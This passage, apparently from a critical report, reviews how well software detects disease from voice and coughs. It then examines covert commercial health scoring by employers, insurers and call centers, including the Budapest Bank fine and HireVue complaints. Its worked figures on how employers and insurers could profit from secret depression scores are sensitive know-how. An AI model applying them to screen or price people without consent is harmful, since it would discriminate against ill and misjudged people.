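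Much of the other evidence on COPD comes from following people already diagnosed with it. In one study that Kafentzis and Arvaniti review, smartwatches recorded everyday speech from 18 patients for about 200 days, and researchers related it to the daily state of their lungs. Comparing each patient's speech over time removes the effect of differences in age and anatomy between people. For the same reason, Kafentzis and Arvaniti argue, this method doesn't support screening people who have no diagnosis. Its results can also be unsound. Another team reported a correlation of 0.998 between predicted and actual symptom scores, but its 418 recordings came from nine people, and the same people appeared in both the training and test data.

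External tests are rare here too. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) describes a model trained to ignore who is speaking. Its developers tested it on speech from 22 people in a separate English-language dataset, where it distinguished asthma from COPD with an F1 of 0.78, averaged over the two diseases. The comparison included no healthy people, so this score does not measure how well the model would detect either disease among callers.

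### Tuberculosis from coughs

Tuberculosis research relies on cough recordings, and early studies reported AUCs of around 0.95. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) points out that many of these studies do not state whether they put all of a person's coughs in either the training set or the test set. Leakage between the two sets may therefore have inflated the AUCs.

*Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids that error and compares three collections of coughs. The best AUC was 0.76 when models were tested on the collection they were trained on, and AUCs were often below 0.6 when they were tested on a different one. The strongest model, trained on data from Zambia, had an AUC of 0.74 on requested coughs from another collection but 0.63 on that collection's natural coughs, the kind a smart speaker would pick up. The paper also cites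 a test of competition-winning models on patients in Peru, where AUCs fell from 0.69–0.74 to 0.48–0.62 even though the recording procedure was nearly the same.

They then looked for the cause in CODA, a collection from several countries in which researchers in each country had used particular phones. Among people without tuberculosis, each country's share of patients with the disease accounted for 95% of the variation in the average score. Two healthy people with similar coughs would therefore have received very different scores if tuberculosis was common in only one of their countries. A more cautious model design reduced this effect but did not remove it.

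The Zambian data allowed a cleaner test of the recording device's effect, because patients had often coughed into several devices at once. Models trained on one phone usually did worse on another. Training on three phones together gave an AUC of 0.732 on a fourth device, compared with 0.655 to 0.725 for training on any one of them. A company with recordings from many kinds of phone could therefore build a model that works better on new devices than a clinic with one recorder could. A simple model based on nine clinical facts, such as age, fever and weight loss, had an AUC of 0.75 in Zambia and about 0.65 in both other collections. Zhang and colleagues take the clinical model's steadiness as a sign that the recordings, more than differences between patients, cause the audio models' failures.

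Cough software can also make mistakes with conditions it was not built to detect. *Cough Audio Recognition for Early Detection of Respiratory Diseases* (2026) acknowledges that its classifier has to assign every cough to one of five categories (COPD, lung cancer, pneumonia, COVID-19 or healthy). None of these would be correct for someone with hay fever. Developers also ran many of the published evaluations of their own cough tests for tuberculosis, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026).

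### Cognitive decline and the sound of ageing

Dementia affects both the words people find and the pauses while they look for them, so there is good reason to expect signs of it in speech, but measuring them has proved difficult. In the standard collection, the Pitt corpus, people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers describe a picture. Software reached nearly 100% accuracy on this corpus from the silent parts alone. People with dementia do pause more, so silence may carry a little real information, but that can hardly explain an almost perfect score. High accuracy on the Pitt corpus therefore means little unless the researchers also report the accuracy from silence alone, a check that the audit of five other collections applied to Parkinson's disease and depression.

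Laguarta and colleagues at MIT reported 93.8% accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease, then reused much of the same software to detect COVID-19 from coughs. They saw this as a sign that some features of the voice reflect many diseases. But software that detects two such different illnesses with over 90% accuracy may simply be good at finding any difference between two groups of recordings, including differences unrelated to illness.

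Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* (October 2026) describes a "speech clock" that predicts age from hundreds of speech and language patterns. Researchers compared its estimates with the real ages of nearly 3,000 Spanish-speaking adults. People who sounded older than they were had more cognitive problems, dementia and signs of accelerated biological ageing.

An insurer already knows its customers' dates of birth, so it could use a recorded call to calculate the same gap between how old a customer sounds and how old they are. But people who sounded older also tended to live in worse social and economic circumstances. Part of the gap may therefore reflect schooling or poverty, and an insurer that used it could charge poorer people more. The researchers tested each person only once, so they do not know whether an older-sounding voice predicts later decline, and Live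 Science reports that the clock is untested in other languages.

### Schizophrenia

People with schizophrenia may speak in a monotone, pause for longer and vary their loudness less than other people. They may also jump between unrelated ideas. *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis* (Landon, 2026) describes a Dutch team that measured 88 features of the voice, including loudness, pauses and intonation, in recordings of diagnosed patients and healthy people. The team's software distinguished the two groups with 86.2% accuracy on speakers it had not been trained on.

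The test used new people, but there is no sign that it used recordings from another clinic. The patients already had a diagnosis, and antipsychotic drugs can slow movement and flatten the voice, so the software may partly have detected the effects of treatment. The figure also doesn't cover people with other illnesses that flatten the voice, such as depression or Parkinson's disease. Landon notes that clinicians' severity scores for one patient can differ by 30% to 50%, which makes the software attractive to psychiatrists but also means it learns from uncertain labels.

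### Heart failure and type 2 diabetes

The daily recordings of hospital patients with heart failure, like much of the work on asthma and COPD, involve people already known to be ill. Monitoring them is easier than detecting disease in someone whose health is unknown.

*Voice EHR* lists diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and chronic pain among the conditions for which researchers have found changes in the voice. A real difference between group averages can still be nearly useless for judging one person. If a measure differs between two groups by 0.3 standard deviations, software using it would rank an ill person above a healthy one only about 58% of the time. People with type 2 diabetes are also older and heavier on average than people without it, and both age and weight can affect the voice. Without the kind of matching that Kafentzis and Arvaniti applied to COPD, a diabetes detector could be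 doing little more than estimating age and weight, which an insurer may already have on file.

### The conditions compared

Few studies include both outside tests and ordinary conversation. The outside test results below come from different tasks and groups of people, so they cannot be used to rank the conditions by how easily software can detect them.

| Condition | Best result on an outside source | Speech used | Ordinary conversation tried? |
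|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AUC 0.71 | At least 30 seconds of talk | Yes, calls with health-plan case managers |
| Parkinson's disease | Balanced accuracy 12.5 points lower in a second Spanish collection | Vowels, syllable drills, reading, free talk | Free talk on people's own phones |
| Acute respiratory illness | None; AUC 0.72 between regions of one clinic network | About 28 seconds of talk | Yes, clinic visits |
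| COVID-19 | AUC 0.68 between two cough collections | Coughs or one read sentence | Yes, clinic visits |
| Tuberculosis | AUC 0.74, but 0.58 on another collection | Coughs | No |
| Asthma | About 70% sensitivity and specificity for several lung conditions together, in the maker's own studies | Six-second vowel | Only grouped with other chronic lung diseases |
| COPD | F1 of 0.78 for telling it from asthma, in 22 people | Held vowel, home recordings or interviews | Yes, online interviews |
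| Alzheimer's disease | None in these studies | Picture description | No |
| Older-sounding speech | None in these studies | Recorded speech in Spanish | No |
| Schizophrenia | None in these studies | Recordings of diagnosed patients | Not outside research |
| Heart failure | None in these studies | Daily recordings in hospital | No |
| Type 2 diabetes | None in these studies | Not specified | No |

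## What a score means for the person screened

The chance that a flagged person has the condition is called the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people screened, so sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough to calculate it.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an employer runs recordings of 10,000 staff through software with 71% sensitivity and specificity, the figure that Abramenko and colleagues reported for Kintsugi's depression model. If 1,000 of the staff (10%) have depression, the software flags 710 of them. It also flags 2,610 (29%) of the 9,000 who do not have depression. Of the 3,320 people flagged, about 21% have depression.

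The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of the people screened who have the condition. When p is small, there are so many healthy people that even a low rate of false flags among them swamps the true ones.

Parkinson's disease is a starker example. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 staff have it and that the software has 85% sensitivity and specificity, well above the 67% that researchers got from vowels over ordinary telephone lines. It would flag 17 of the 20, along with 1,497 people who do not have it.

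| Among 10,000 people | Depression, 71% test | Parkinson's, 85% test |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 1,000 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 710 | 17 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,610 | 1,497 |
| Missed | 290 | 3 |
| Share of flagged people who have it | 21% | 1.1% |
| Share of cleared people who have it | 4.3% | 0.04% |

For half of the Parkinson's flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than 17 of the 9,980 people without the disease, a specificity of more than 99.8%.

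Published predictive values are often much higher than 21%, because studies tend to recruit many ill people. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (Min, Yeum and colleagues, 2025) reports on 92 patients with bipolar disorder who were recorded at intervals over a year at a hospital in Seoul. The speaker was moderately or severely depressed in 42% of the recordings, and 62% of the software's flags were correct. With the same sensitivity (72.5%) and specificity (67.4%), about 20% of its flags would be correct in the employer's workforce.

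Software that detects nothing can still have a respectable predictive value if the condition is common among the people tested. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* reports a predictive value of 56% for a model trained on pregnant women's recordings, but 56% of all the women in the sample had a positive questionnaire result. The researchers calculate that in a population where 12% had a positive result, about 12% of the model's flags would be correct.

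### Why a weak test still pays

An employer that cares only about averages does not need most flags to be right. Suppose the same 10,000 people apply for 1,000 jobs. If the employer picks at random, about 100 of the new staff will have depression. If it picks at random from the people the software cleared, about 43 will.

An employer could also ignore the cut-off and hire the 1,000 applicants with the lowest scores. If the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, only about ten of those hired would have depression. Real scores seldom fit bell curves this well at the extremes, but the calculation shows that anyone sorting people by score can get more from a model than its headline accuracy suggests.

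If the employer expects each depressed employee to cost it $5,000 a year in absence and lost work, hiring from the cleared group saves about $280,000 a year. The employer loses little by turning away 2,610 healthy people, because it has ten applicants for every job. If it had 1,100 applicants for 1,000 jobs, it could not reject a third of them and still fill the jobs.

This saving depends on the software working on the employer's own recordings. If the AUC there is close to 0.5, as it was for Kintsugi's model when researchers compared its scores with pregnant women's PHQ-8 answers, depression is about as common in the cleared group as in the flagged group. The employer then gains nothing, while the applicants it rejects lose as much as they would if the software worked. The saving also shrinks if interviewers already turn away people who sound flat or tired.

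Suppose an insurer uses voice screening to set prices, and depression adds $3,000 a year to a customer's claims. Shared among all 10,000 customers, the extra claims come to $300 each. If the insurer instead charged each group its own average, each flagged customer would pay about $640 and each cleared customer about $130. Compared with the single price, the 2,610 people wrongly flagged would pay about $340 a year more, and the 290 people with depression whom the software missed would pay about $170 less.

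The insurer's total income would be the same under either scheme. It gains only if the lower price draws cleared customers away from its rivals. Those rivals are then left with costlier customers, which gives them a reason to start scoring too.

A marketer risks even less. Of every 1,000 flagged people who see an advert, about 214 have depression, compared with 100 in the general population, so a seller of sleep remedies or high-interest loans would reach people with depression about twice as often. A healthy person can ignore the advert, but someone with depression may see it when they are least able to judge the offer, and an advert on a shared screen could reveal the illness to their family. In marketing, unlike hiring, correct flags may therefore do more harm than mistaken ones.

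### Why more recordings may not help

An employer or smart-speaker company could score the same person many times. If the results from 21 calls were independent and each was right 71% of the time, the majority result would be right about 98% of the time, and about 84% of the flagged employees would have depression.

Results from the same voice are not independent, though. A score reflects any illness, the speaker's usual voice, and chance variation from call to call, and averaging across calls removes only the chance variation. Someone with a naturally quiet, flat voice can get a high score every time. If stable differences between speakers account for half of the score variation unrelated to illness, even an unlimited number of calls would raise accuracy only from 71% to about 78%, again assuming bell curves. If they account for four-fifths, the limit is about 73%.

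Kintsugi trains its model to give similar scores to two clips of the same voice, which may make this problem worse. A company that sees the same person flagged on ten calls could mistake that consistency for evidence that the flag is correct.

In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (October 2026) tested what is gained by averaging a person's recordings. Their data included 13,600 video diaries by 219 responders to the World Trade Center attacks, who recorded themselves daily for up to 90 days and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on the same days. The researchers measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length, then split each person's diaries into two halves and compared the averages. The halves agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.98.

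None of these very stable averages had a correlation above about 0.15 with the severity of symptoms, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The diaries showed precisely how each person usually sounds, but this was almost no guide to how ill they were. The study could not rule out weak correlations, and it tested four simple measures one at a time, so a large model that combines many cues might do better.

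A model can also learn to recognise individuals. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to detect depression on 5,117 clips from the DAIC-WOZ interviews, then tested them on 714 clips from 38 people. When all the training clips came from other people, one model was 59% accurate, below the 70% it would get by calling everyone in the full collection healthy. When 714 of the training clips came from the same 38 people, it was 98% accurate. It could also name the speaker 91% of the time, so it had probably learned whose voice went with which label.

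If an employer trained software on its own calls, with sick-leave records as labels, the model might recognise the voice of someone who once took leave for depression and keep flagging them long after they had recovered.

### Comparing a voice with its own past

Comparing people with their own earlier recordings avoids the problem of naturally quiet voices, but there is still little evidence that it works. Zabalza-Zudaire and colleagues, who are planning a study that follows patients over time, write that most research on depression in speech is based on single occasions.

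Min and colleagues tried both designs on the same patients. Software that compared different people's recordings had an AUC of 0.76. Software that used the change between visits to detect a return of depression had an AUC of 0.70. This second version caught about half of the 24 relapses, and about 70% of its alarms were false. When the researchers added recordings from patients with major depression, who don't have the manic episodes of bipolar disorder, its AUC fell to 0.505. Those patients' voices may change differently, though the added data also made relapses a smaller share of the total. All the interviews took place in one room with the same type of recorder, conditions an employer could not arrange.

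Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, built a separate model for each of 11 people with recurrent depression. The models used up to a year of phone and smartwatch data, including a short daily voice recording, to predict that evening's self-rating on a 20-point scale. For eight people, the simpler type of model was more accurate than using the person's past average rating, by 0.05 to 1.23 points. Voice contributed noticeably in four people. No model reached the accuracy target the team had set in advance. Each model also needed at least 60 days of training data that included the person's own mood ratings, which a covert analyst would not have.

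The diary study found no link between a responder's PTSD symptoms and daily departures from their own average pitch, loudness or pace (correlations between −0.03 and 0.04). Yeh and colleagues cite other research on the same diaries in which people's words did vary with their symptoms (correlations of 0.21 to 0.30). The study of 289 students found that their voices were quieter and lower on days when their mood was worse. Changes in the voice may therefore track passing mood better than illness.

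*Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples* (Cummins, White and colleagues, 2025) lists fatigue, hydration, emotion, medication and the menstrual cycle among the causes of change in healthy voices. It describes a study in which 45 healthy women recorded themselves three times a day for a week. Their voices changed significantly during the day but not across the week. If an employer compared a morning call with an evening one, any difference could be due to the time of day.

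A person's baseline goes out of date over the years. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) lists ageing, vocal damage, medical treatment and deliberate voice training, which some transgender people undertake, among the causes of lasting change. Software that compared someone who had trained their voice with their old recordings would find a large change that illness had not caused.

### Speakers the software misjudges more often

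The 21% figure is an average, and some groups of healthy people are wrongly flagged far more often than others. The clearest evidence comes from a UK test of dementia-screening software, *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*. The software wrongly flagged 67 of 202 healthy multilingual people (33%), compared with 29 of 219 healthy people who spoke only English (13%). The rate was highest among Somali speakers, at 37%. Among South Asian speakers with South Yorkshire accents, most of the false flags were for dementia rather than mild impairment.

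Accent may not be the main reason the software did worse on multilingual speakers. Speech-recognition software transcribed them about as well as the other group, and models that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant gap when trained on the project's own recordings. The gap came from models that analysed the words, especially in tests of memory, fluency and reading. But when the researchers trained the models on a standard US collection, even the sound-only models did worse on multilingual speakers. All the multilingual participants were healthy, so the study could not measure how often the software would miss dementia in multilingual people.

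Age also causes errors. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) linked timing measures such as pauses to depression, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for scores on a short test of memory and thinking. Slow speech in an older person may therefore reflect cognitive decline more than low mood. The study found no sign of depression in pitch, perhaps because ageing alters pitch more than depression does. The paper warns that models trained on younger adults may fail on older people. Of the 48 people wrongly flagged in the study, 43 were women.

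A word-based model seems less affected by age. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) reports AUCs of about 0.83 for both men and women in a general sample, and 0.75 for men and 0.78 for women in a sample of older people.

Evidence on stammering is less direct. According to *Cripping AI* (2026), voice commands and captioning tools often have great difficulty with people who stammer. Software that relies on a transcript would inherit any resulting transcription errors, and software that measures pauses could count the blocks in stammered speech as signs of depression or dementia. None of the studies described here measured how often this happens.

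The same is true for deaf speakers, though one dispute shows how an error could arise. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed claims for a deaf, Indigenous employee of the software company Intuit who had missed a promotion after an automated video interview. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports her allegation that HireVue's interview tool could not accurately transcribe her speech. The claims concern scores for interview performance, not health, but a depression model that analysed the same transcript would be working from the same errors.

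A cold can cause a temporary error in software that screens for depression. Ravi and Noufi explain that an acute respiratory infection swells the upper airway, alters how sound passes through the nose, and changes breathing and the timing of speech, which depression software also uses. Conversely, *Voice EHR* describes people whose voices had changed because of multiple sclerosis, a thyroid condition or an irregular heartbeat, and warns that software could mistake such changes for an infection. Averaging over several months would reduce the effect of a cold, but software that looks for sudden changes would be more likely to react to it.

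### A score the person never sees

Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) reports that the Intuit employee allegedly received automated feedback advising her to "practice active listening". That feedback gave her something to contest, and her lawyers treat it as evidence that the process disadvantaged her because she is deaf.

An applicant turned down because of a secret depression score is not told about it, and so has no reason to dispute it with a doctor's letter. A Somali speaker has no way to discover that the software flags Somali speakers nearly three times as often as people who speak only English. Legal rights to see and correct personal data are of little use to someone who does not know that the score exists or which company holds it.

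Secrecy also prevents an employer from following a weak test with a second one, as is usually done. If the 3,320 flagged employees filled in a depression questionnaire with 85% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were unrelated to the software's, about 604 people with depression and 392 without it would still be flagged, raising the share of correct flags from 21% to 61%. An employer screening in secret cannot send out the questionnaire without revealing what it is doing, so all 2,610 false flags remain.

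## Call-center calls, job interviews and insurers

There is no confirmed public case of an employer, insurer or platform secretly screening people's voices for illness. The closest known case is a Hungarian bank that secretly scored its callers for anger. Such screening would be hidden, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

The strongest evidence on commercial voice analysis is documented use, where a regulator, a researcher or the company itself has described software running on real callers or staff. A product on sale is weaker evidence, because it shows that a vendor will supply the analysis but not that any buyer has used it covertly. The weakest evidence is feasibility, where the recordings and the software both exist but there is no sign that anyone has combined them.

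| Practice | Evidence | Aimed at illness? | Did the speakers know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a bank's callers by anger | Documented use | No | No |
| Screening health-plan members for depression | Documented use | Yes | Yes, according to vendors |
| Scoring call-center customers for depression or dementia | On sale | Yes | Up to the buyer |
| Scoring staff for burnout | On sale | Yes | Up to the employer |
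| Scoring job interviews for illness | Feasible | Yes | No known use |

### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls and, between May 2018 and September 2021, analyzed them with software. Each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords, silences and people talking over each other. It also measured the speed, volume and tone of the speech to estimate how the customer had felt. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. Employees picked people from this list, and customer service phoned them to find out what was wrong. The bank kept each result with its recording for 45 days. Most of these details come from *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary by the Hungarian data-protection authority on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).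 The law firm Lewis Silkin (2022) gives the dates and the list of measures.

The bank admitted that it had not told customers about the analysis. According to Lewis Silkin, its reason was that mentioning the analysis would make the introduction to each call too long. Customers couldn't object either, because the system could not exclude anyone, and the bank knew this when it planned the system.

The bank also scored its own staff. *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, by the law firm CMS, lists rating the quality of employees' work and making them more efficient among the bank's purposes. The regulator found that the bank had no system to protect these employees.

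The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data, but every call had a unique number that linked it to a customer. The bank had also acknowledged in an impact assessment that the analysis posed a high risk to customers' rights. The regulator found that the bank had not put the safeguards in that assessment into practice.

The regulator learned of the analysis during a different procedure and opened an investigation in 2021. In February 2022 it fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 to €700,000. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and allowed any of the processing to continue only if that processing complied with the law. It also considered the emotion software too poor for the bank's purposes. A 2025 report by CMS still listed the fine as Hungary's highest under the EU's general data-protection law.

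Budapest Bank ranked calls by anger and was not looking for illness, so a quiet, depressed caller would probably have ranked near the bottom. But the software measured speed, volume and silence, which are among the speech features that most often change in depression. To score the same calls for low mood, the bank would have needed a different model but no new recordings. Its compliance staff had documented the risk in writing, yet the analysis ran for more than three years.

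### Scoring callers and agents

Software can score every call at a call center, not just the few a supervisor can listen to. Modulate, one vendor, takes audio from common phone and meeting systems, including Genesys, Twilio and Microsoft Teams. It scores every call in real time and sends the results to the buyer's customer database. It lists vocal stress, coercion and "lying indicators" among the cues it can detect.

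Other products go further and look for specific illnesses. Canary Ambient, sold by the Utah company Canary Speech, analyses conversations for signs of anxiety, depression, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. According to Med-Tech News, it can tell an agent from a customer, and the buyer can choose to score either or both. It connects to contact-center platforms and healthcare systems. Canary Speech (2026) announced in June that the product was available in Zoom's app marketplace for telehealth visits.

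Canary Ambient is the clearest example of health inference on sale for ordinary business calls. Med-Tech News mentions "vulnerability analysis", which suggests a benign use. A bank that recognises a confused customer can slow down, repeat the terms or offer to call back with a relative on the line. But a salesperson could use the same alert to find someone who is easy to persuade. There is no public evidence that any buyer has run Canary Ambient on customers who had not agreed to it.

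Cogito, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made call-center software that tracked interruptions and rapid speech in customers and agents, and advised agents during calls. In 2016 MIT News reported that Cogito had also developed a phone app to monitor symptoms of PTSD in returning soldiers. The app collected data from the phone's sensors in the background, along with voice recordings.

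The health work later became a separate company, CompanionMx, whose patients recorded audio diaries in an app. Biometric Update's *Extension of voice biometrics to predict health and behavior raises privacy concerns* (2019) reports that more than 1,500 patients had tried the product over seven years, and that it had some success predicting depression and PTSD. Its funders included the US military's research agency. There is no sign that Cogito scored call-center customers for PTSD, and the split may have made that less likely. But Cogito had built both products from the same kind of analysis, so a call-analytics vendor would not need expertise in a new field to offer health scores.

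A company can also benefit from signs of illness in a voice without naming an illness. Voicesense, another vendor, told prospective clients that it could predict from someone's voice whether they would default on a loan or succeed in a job. Biometric Update reports that in Voicesense's trial with a bank, 6% of the customers it rated low-risk defaulted, compared with 27% of those it rated high-risk. If the two groups were the same size, the high-risk group contained 82% of the people who defaulted and 44% of those who repaid. A comparison with the bank's ordinary credit checks would be more useful, since the voice scores may have added little to them.

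Illness can cost people their income, so some of what the Voicesense model detected may have been poor health. Robert D'Ovidio, a criminologist at Drexel University, warned that a lender could discriminate against a mortgage applicant whose voice revealed a medical condition. The lender might not know it was doing so, because it would see only the applicant's credit risk.

### Insurers' calls and claims

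Insurers have documented programmes for detecting depression from the voice, and the known ones operate openly. In 2022 Axios reported that insurers and hospitals were installing software for this on incoming and outgoing calls. With patients' explicit permission, it alerted staff in real time that a caller might be anxious or depressed, so that they could refer the caller for help. Employers were interested in using it on staff help lines.

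Software can also score calls long after they end, as it did in the Highmark study. According to Digital Health Hub, Kintsugi ran more than 16,000 recorded clinical calls through its model for a network of healthcare providers. When software scores recordings, no nurse is on the line to check a flagged call, and a covert user would probably work the same way.

How an insurer uses a depression score depends on how it makes money. An insurer that must keep a member at a fixed price saves money by finding depression early and paying for treatment, while one that can refuse applicants or charge them more gains by finding it before selling them a policy. Yoav Degani, the chief executive of Voicesense, told reporters that the company's software could predict insurance claims. For a health insurer, that largely means predicting illness, even if the score isn't labeled as a health measure.

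Insurers and governments have also used voice analysis to look for fraud. Vendors argued that lying causes stress and that stress measurably changes the voice. Some British motor insurers put such software on their claims lines in the early 2000s. From 2007 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions tried it with local councils on people claiming benefits by phone. Claimants whom the software rated low-risk could have their claims processed faster, while the others faced more checks. The department abandoned the idea in 2010 because the results varied too much between councils. Independent tests have mostly found lie detection from the voice no better than guessing, though it is still sold, as Modulate's list shows.

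Fraud scores matter here because a claimant who is in pain or has an anxiety disorder may also sound stressed. People who claim sickness benefits or health insurance are often ill, so a fraud score could single out the sickest of them even though nobody was trying to measure sickness.

AI agents that answer calls make another kind of health analysis feasible. eHealth, a US agency that sells health insurance, moved such agents from a pilot into full-time use after struggling with its call volume, especially during the yearly enrolment period for Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people (Vartabedian, 2026, *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*). Nothing suggests that eHealth analyses its callers' health. But many of them are older people phoning about medical cover, and an AI agent has to process their speech anyway. Callers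 would hear no difference if the system also gave them a health score.

### Job interviews

Of all the settings an employer controls, a recorded job interview is the easiest one in which to infer health. It resembles the recordings used to train developers' models more closely than a phone call does. In a one-way video interview, an applicant sits alone, usually somewhere quiet, and answers preset questions on a laptop, much like the speakers in Kintsugi's training data. The recording contains only one voice, so no other speakers have to be separated out. Everyone answers the same questions, which removes differences in topic, and a few minutes of speech is plenty for a model that needs 30 seconds.

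Job interviews still differ in ways that could lower accuracy. Applicants are often nervous, and Kintsugi's model can't distinguish anxiety from depression. They try to sound lively, which could hide a flat voice. Some read prepared answers aloud, which is the kind of speech the model handled worst. How much these effects would matter in a real interview is unknown.

HireVue, one of the best-known companies that sell recorded video interviews, used to score applicants partly on their facial expressions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, and said that applicants' words were a much better guide. Research on depression also suggests that the words of ordinary speech matter more than the voice. A company that analysed only transcripts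 could therefore still infer a good deal about an applicant's mood.

The March 2025 complaint over Intuit's use of HireVue went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Public Justice's press release (2025) refers to the deaf employee, a customer service worker, as D.K. According to HR Dive, she asked for captions written by a person. She alleges that the tool left out subtitles for some spoken questions and instructions, Bloomberg Government reports. Intuit and HireVue deny wrongdoing.

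If the allegations are right, an employer can screen out people with a disability without inferring that they have one. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warned that those relying on AI hiring tools face increasing legal risk.

AI interviews a growing number of job applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment at a company that received 70,884 job applications. According to the summary of the design in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Among the 53,660 that went directly to a human or an AI, the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire.

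These results give other employers a reason to switch to automated interviews, and each switch produces thousands of standardised recordings of people talking to a machine. The experiment had nothing to do with health, but a depression model as accurate as Kintsugi's would wrongly flag about 17,500 of its 67,056 applicants if 10% of them had depression.

Keeping a human in charge of hiring would not necessarily prevent covert health inference, because a score labeled "energy" or "engagement" might look to recruiters like an ordinary rating. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that an AI interviewer can sound fluent while going beyond what candidates consented to or rewarding a style of communication that has nothing to do with the job. Such a system would give lower scores to people who speak slowly and flatly because of depression or Parkinson's disease.

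### Burnout scores for employers

Vendors openly sell burnout detection to employers. David Liu, chief executive of Sonde Health, explained on a People Managing People podcast for HR staff how the voice could give insight into employees' mental health. Webex advertises early burnout detection to contact centers, though a tool could do that from workloads and shift patterns without analysing voices. On its sales page *Solving Agent Burnout*, Canary Speech promises to detect "physiological signs of stress, fatigue, and burnout" as agents talk, with no extra step for them.

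The research behind these promises is thin. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, two looked at stress, four at fatigue and none at burnout. Stress seems to affect the voice, but not consistently. *Voice Signatures Momentary Psychological Stress* (2026) linked passing stress to several vocal features in daily life, but the links did not hold across languages, speaking tasks, or men and women. French-speaking women, for example, became louder under stress. Depressed people tend to speak more quietly, so the two changes could cancel out in someone who is both stressed and depressed. The closest workplace evidence, the study of call-center operators, concerned depressive symptoms rather than burnout.

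Canary's sales page for employers focuses largely on staff turnover. It puts the cost of replacing one agent at $10,000 to $20,000 and annual turnover at 30% to 50%. A center with 200 agents and 40% turnover would lose 80 a year, at a cost of $800,000 to $1.6 million. An employer could use the scores to reduce that cost by giving exhausted staff lighter shifts. It could also avoid hiring people who sound likely to burn out, or let them go before they cost more. The sales page describes only the supportive use, but the savings would not show which use produced them.

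Kang Hsu, Canary's chief medical officer, makes a more careful case in *The Silent Signals of Burnout* (2026). Hsu gives the example of a pilot who learns just before a flight that a close friend has died. The pilot has no mental illness and isn't tired, but may be unfit to fly. A 40-second speech sample might prompt someone to check on the pilot the same day. Hsu thinks the argument is much stronger for pilots, doctors and police officers than for jobs in which a bad day does little harm. Call-center work, where Canary also sells the software, seems to belong to the second group.

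Hsu also lists safeguards. Employees must understand what the software measures and how the employer will use the results, and a high score should lead to a human review and an offer of support. Hsu says the tool should never become covert surveillance or a "hidden tribunal". These are voluntary recommendations to employers that buy the software.

In October 2025, Canary Speech launched a version of Ambient that runs continuously in hospitals (Canary Speech, 2025). It detects verbal aggression and signs of burnout in clinicians, so the same system can monitor both patients and staff. Chief executive Henry O'Connell says the aggression feature measures a room's overall risk and does not profile individuals, but in a room with one patient, the score mostly reflects that patient.

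O'Connell (2026), in *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch*, writes that voice scores for stress, mood and energy are moving into wellness platforms and HR dashboards, and predicts that more than 100 large organisations will be using voice-based health assessments by early 2027. This is a vendor's forecast about its own market, so the real number may be lower. The effect on employees' privacy depends largely on whether a dashboard shows managers individual scores or a team average. Averaging hides each person's result in a group of 500 but hardly does so in a team of four.

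### Kintsugi's closure and the free model

Until 2026, a company that wanted a tested model for detecting depression from speech had to build one or buy access from a vendor, which might ask about consent. Kintsugi spent seven years and $30 million on its technology, then closed in February 2026 and published most of its work for anyone to download.

Kintsugi had been seeking FDA clearance through De Novo, a route for new kinds of low-risk medical device. Its slides list four hour-long formal meetings with the agency from 2022 to 2025. The early meetings covered what should count as a true diagnosis and how to design the main trial. The later ones covered the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and whether the results would be useful to clinicians.

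According to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work, more than half of its total spending, and never filed its application. Innolitics sells help with FDA clearance, so it has an interest in presenting the process as hard to manage alone, but *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026), an article in The Verge, gives a similar account. Federal government shutdowns slowed the process further, and Kintsugi ran out of money before its final submission. Grace Chang turned down short-term funding that she considered predatory, including an offer of about $50,000 a week in exchange for $1 million in equity. The company withheld its technology for detecting synthetic voices, partly for security reasons.

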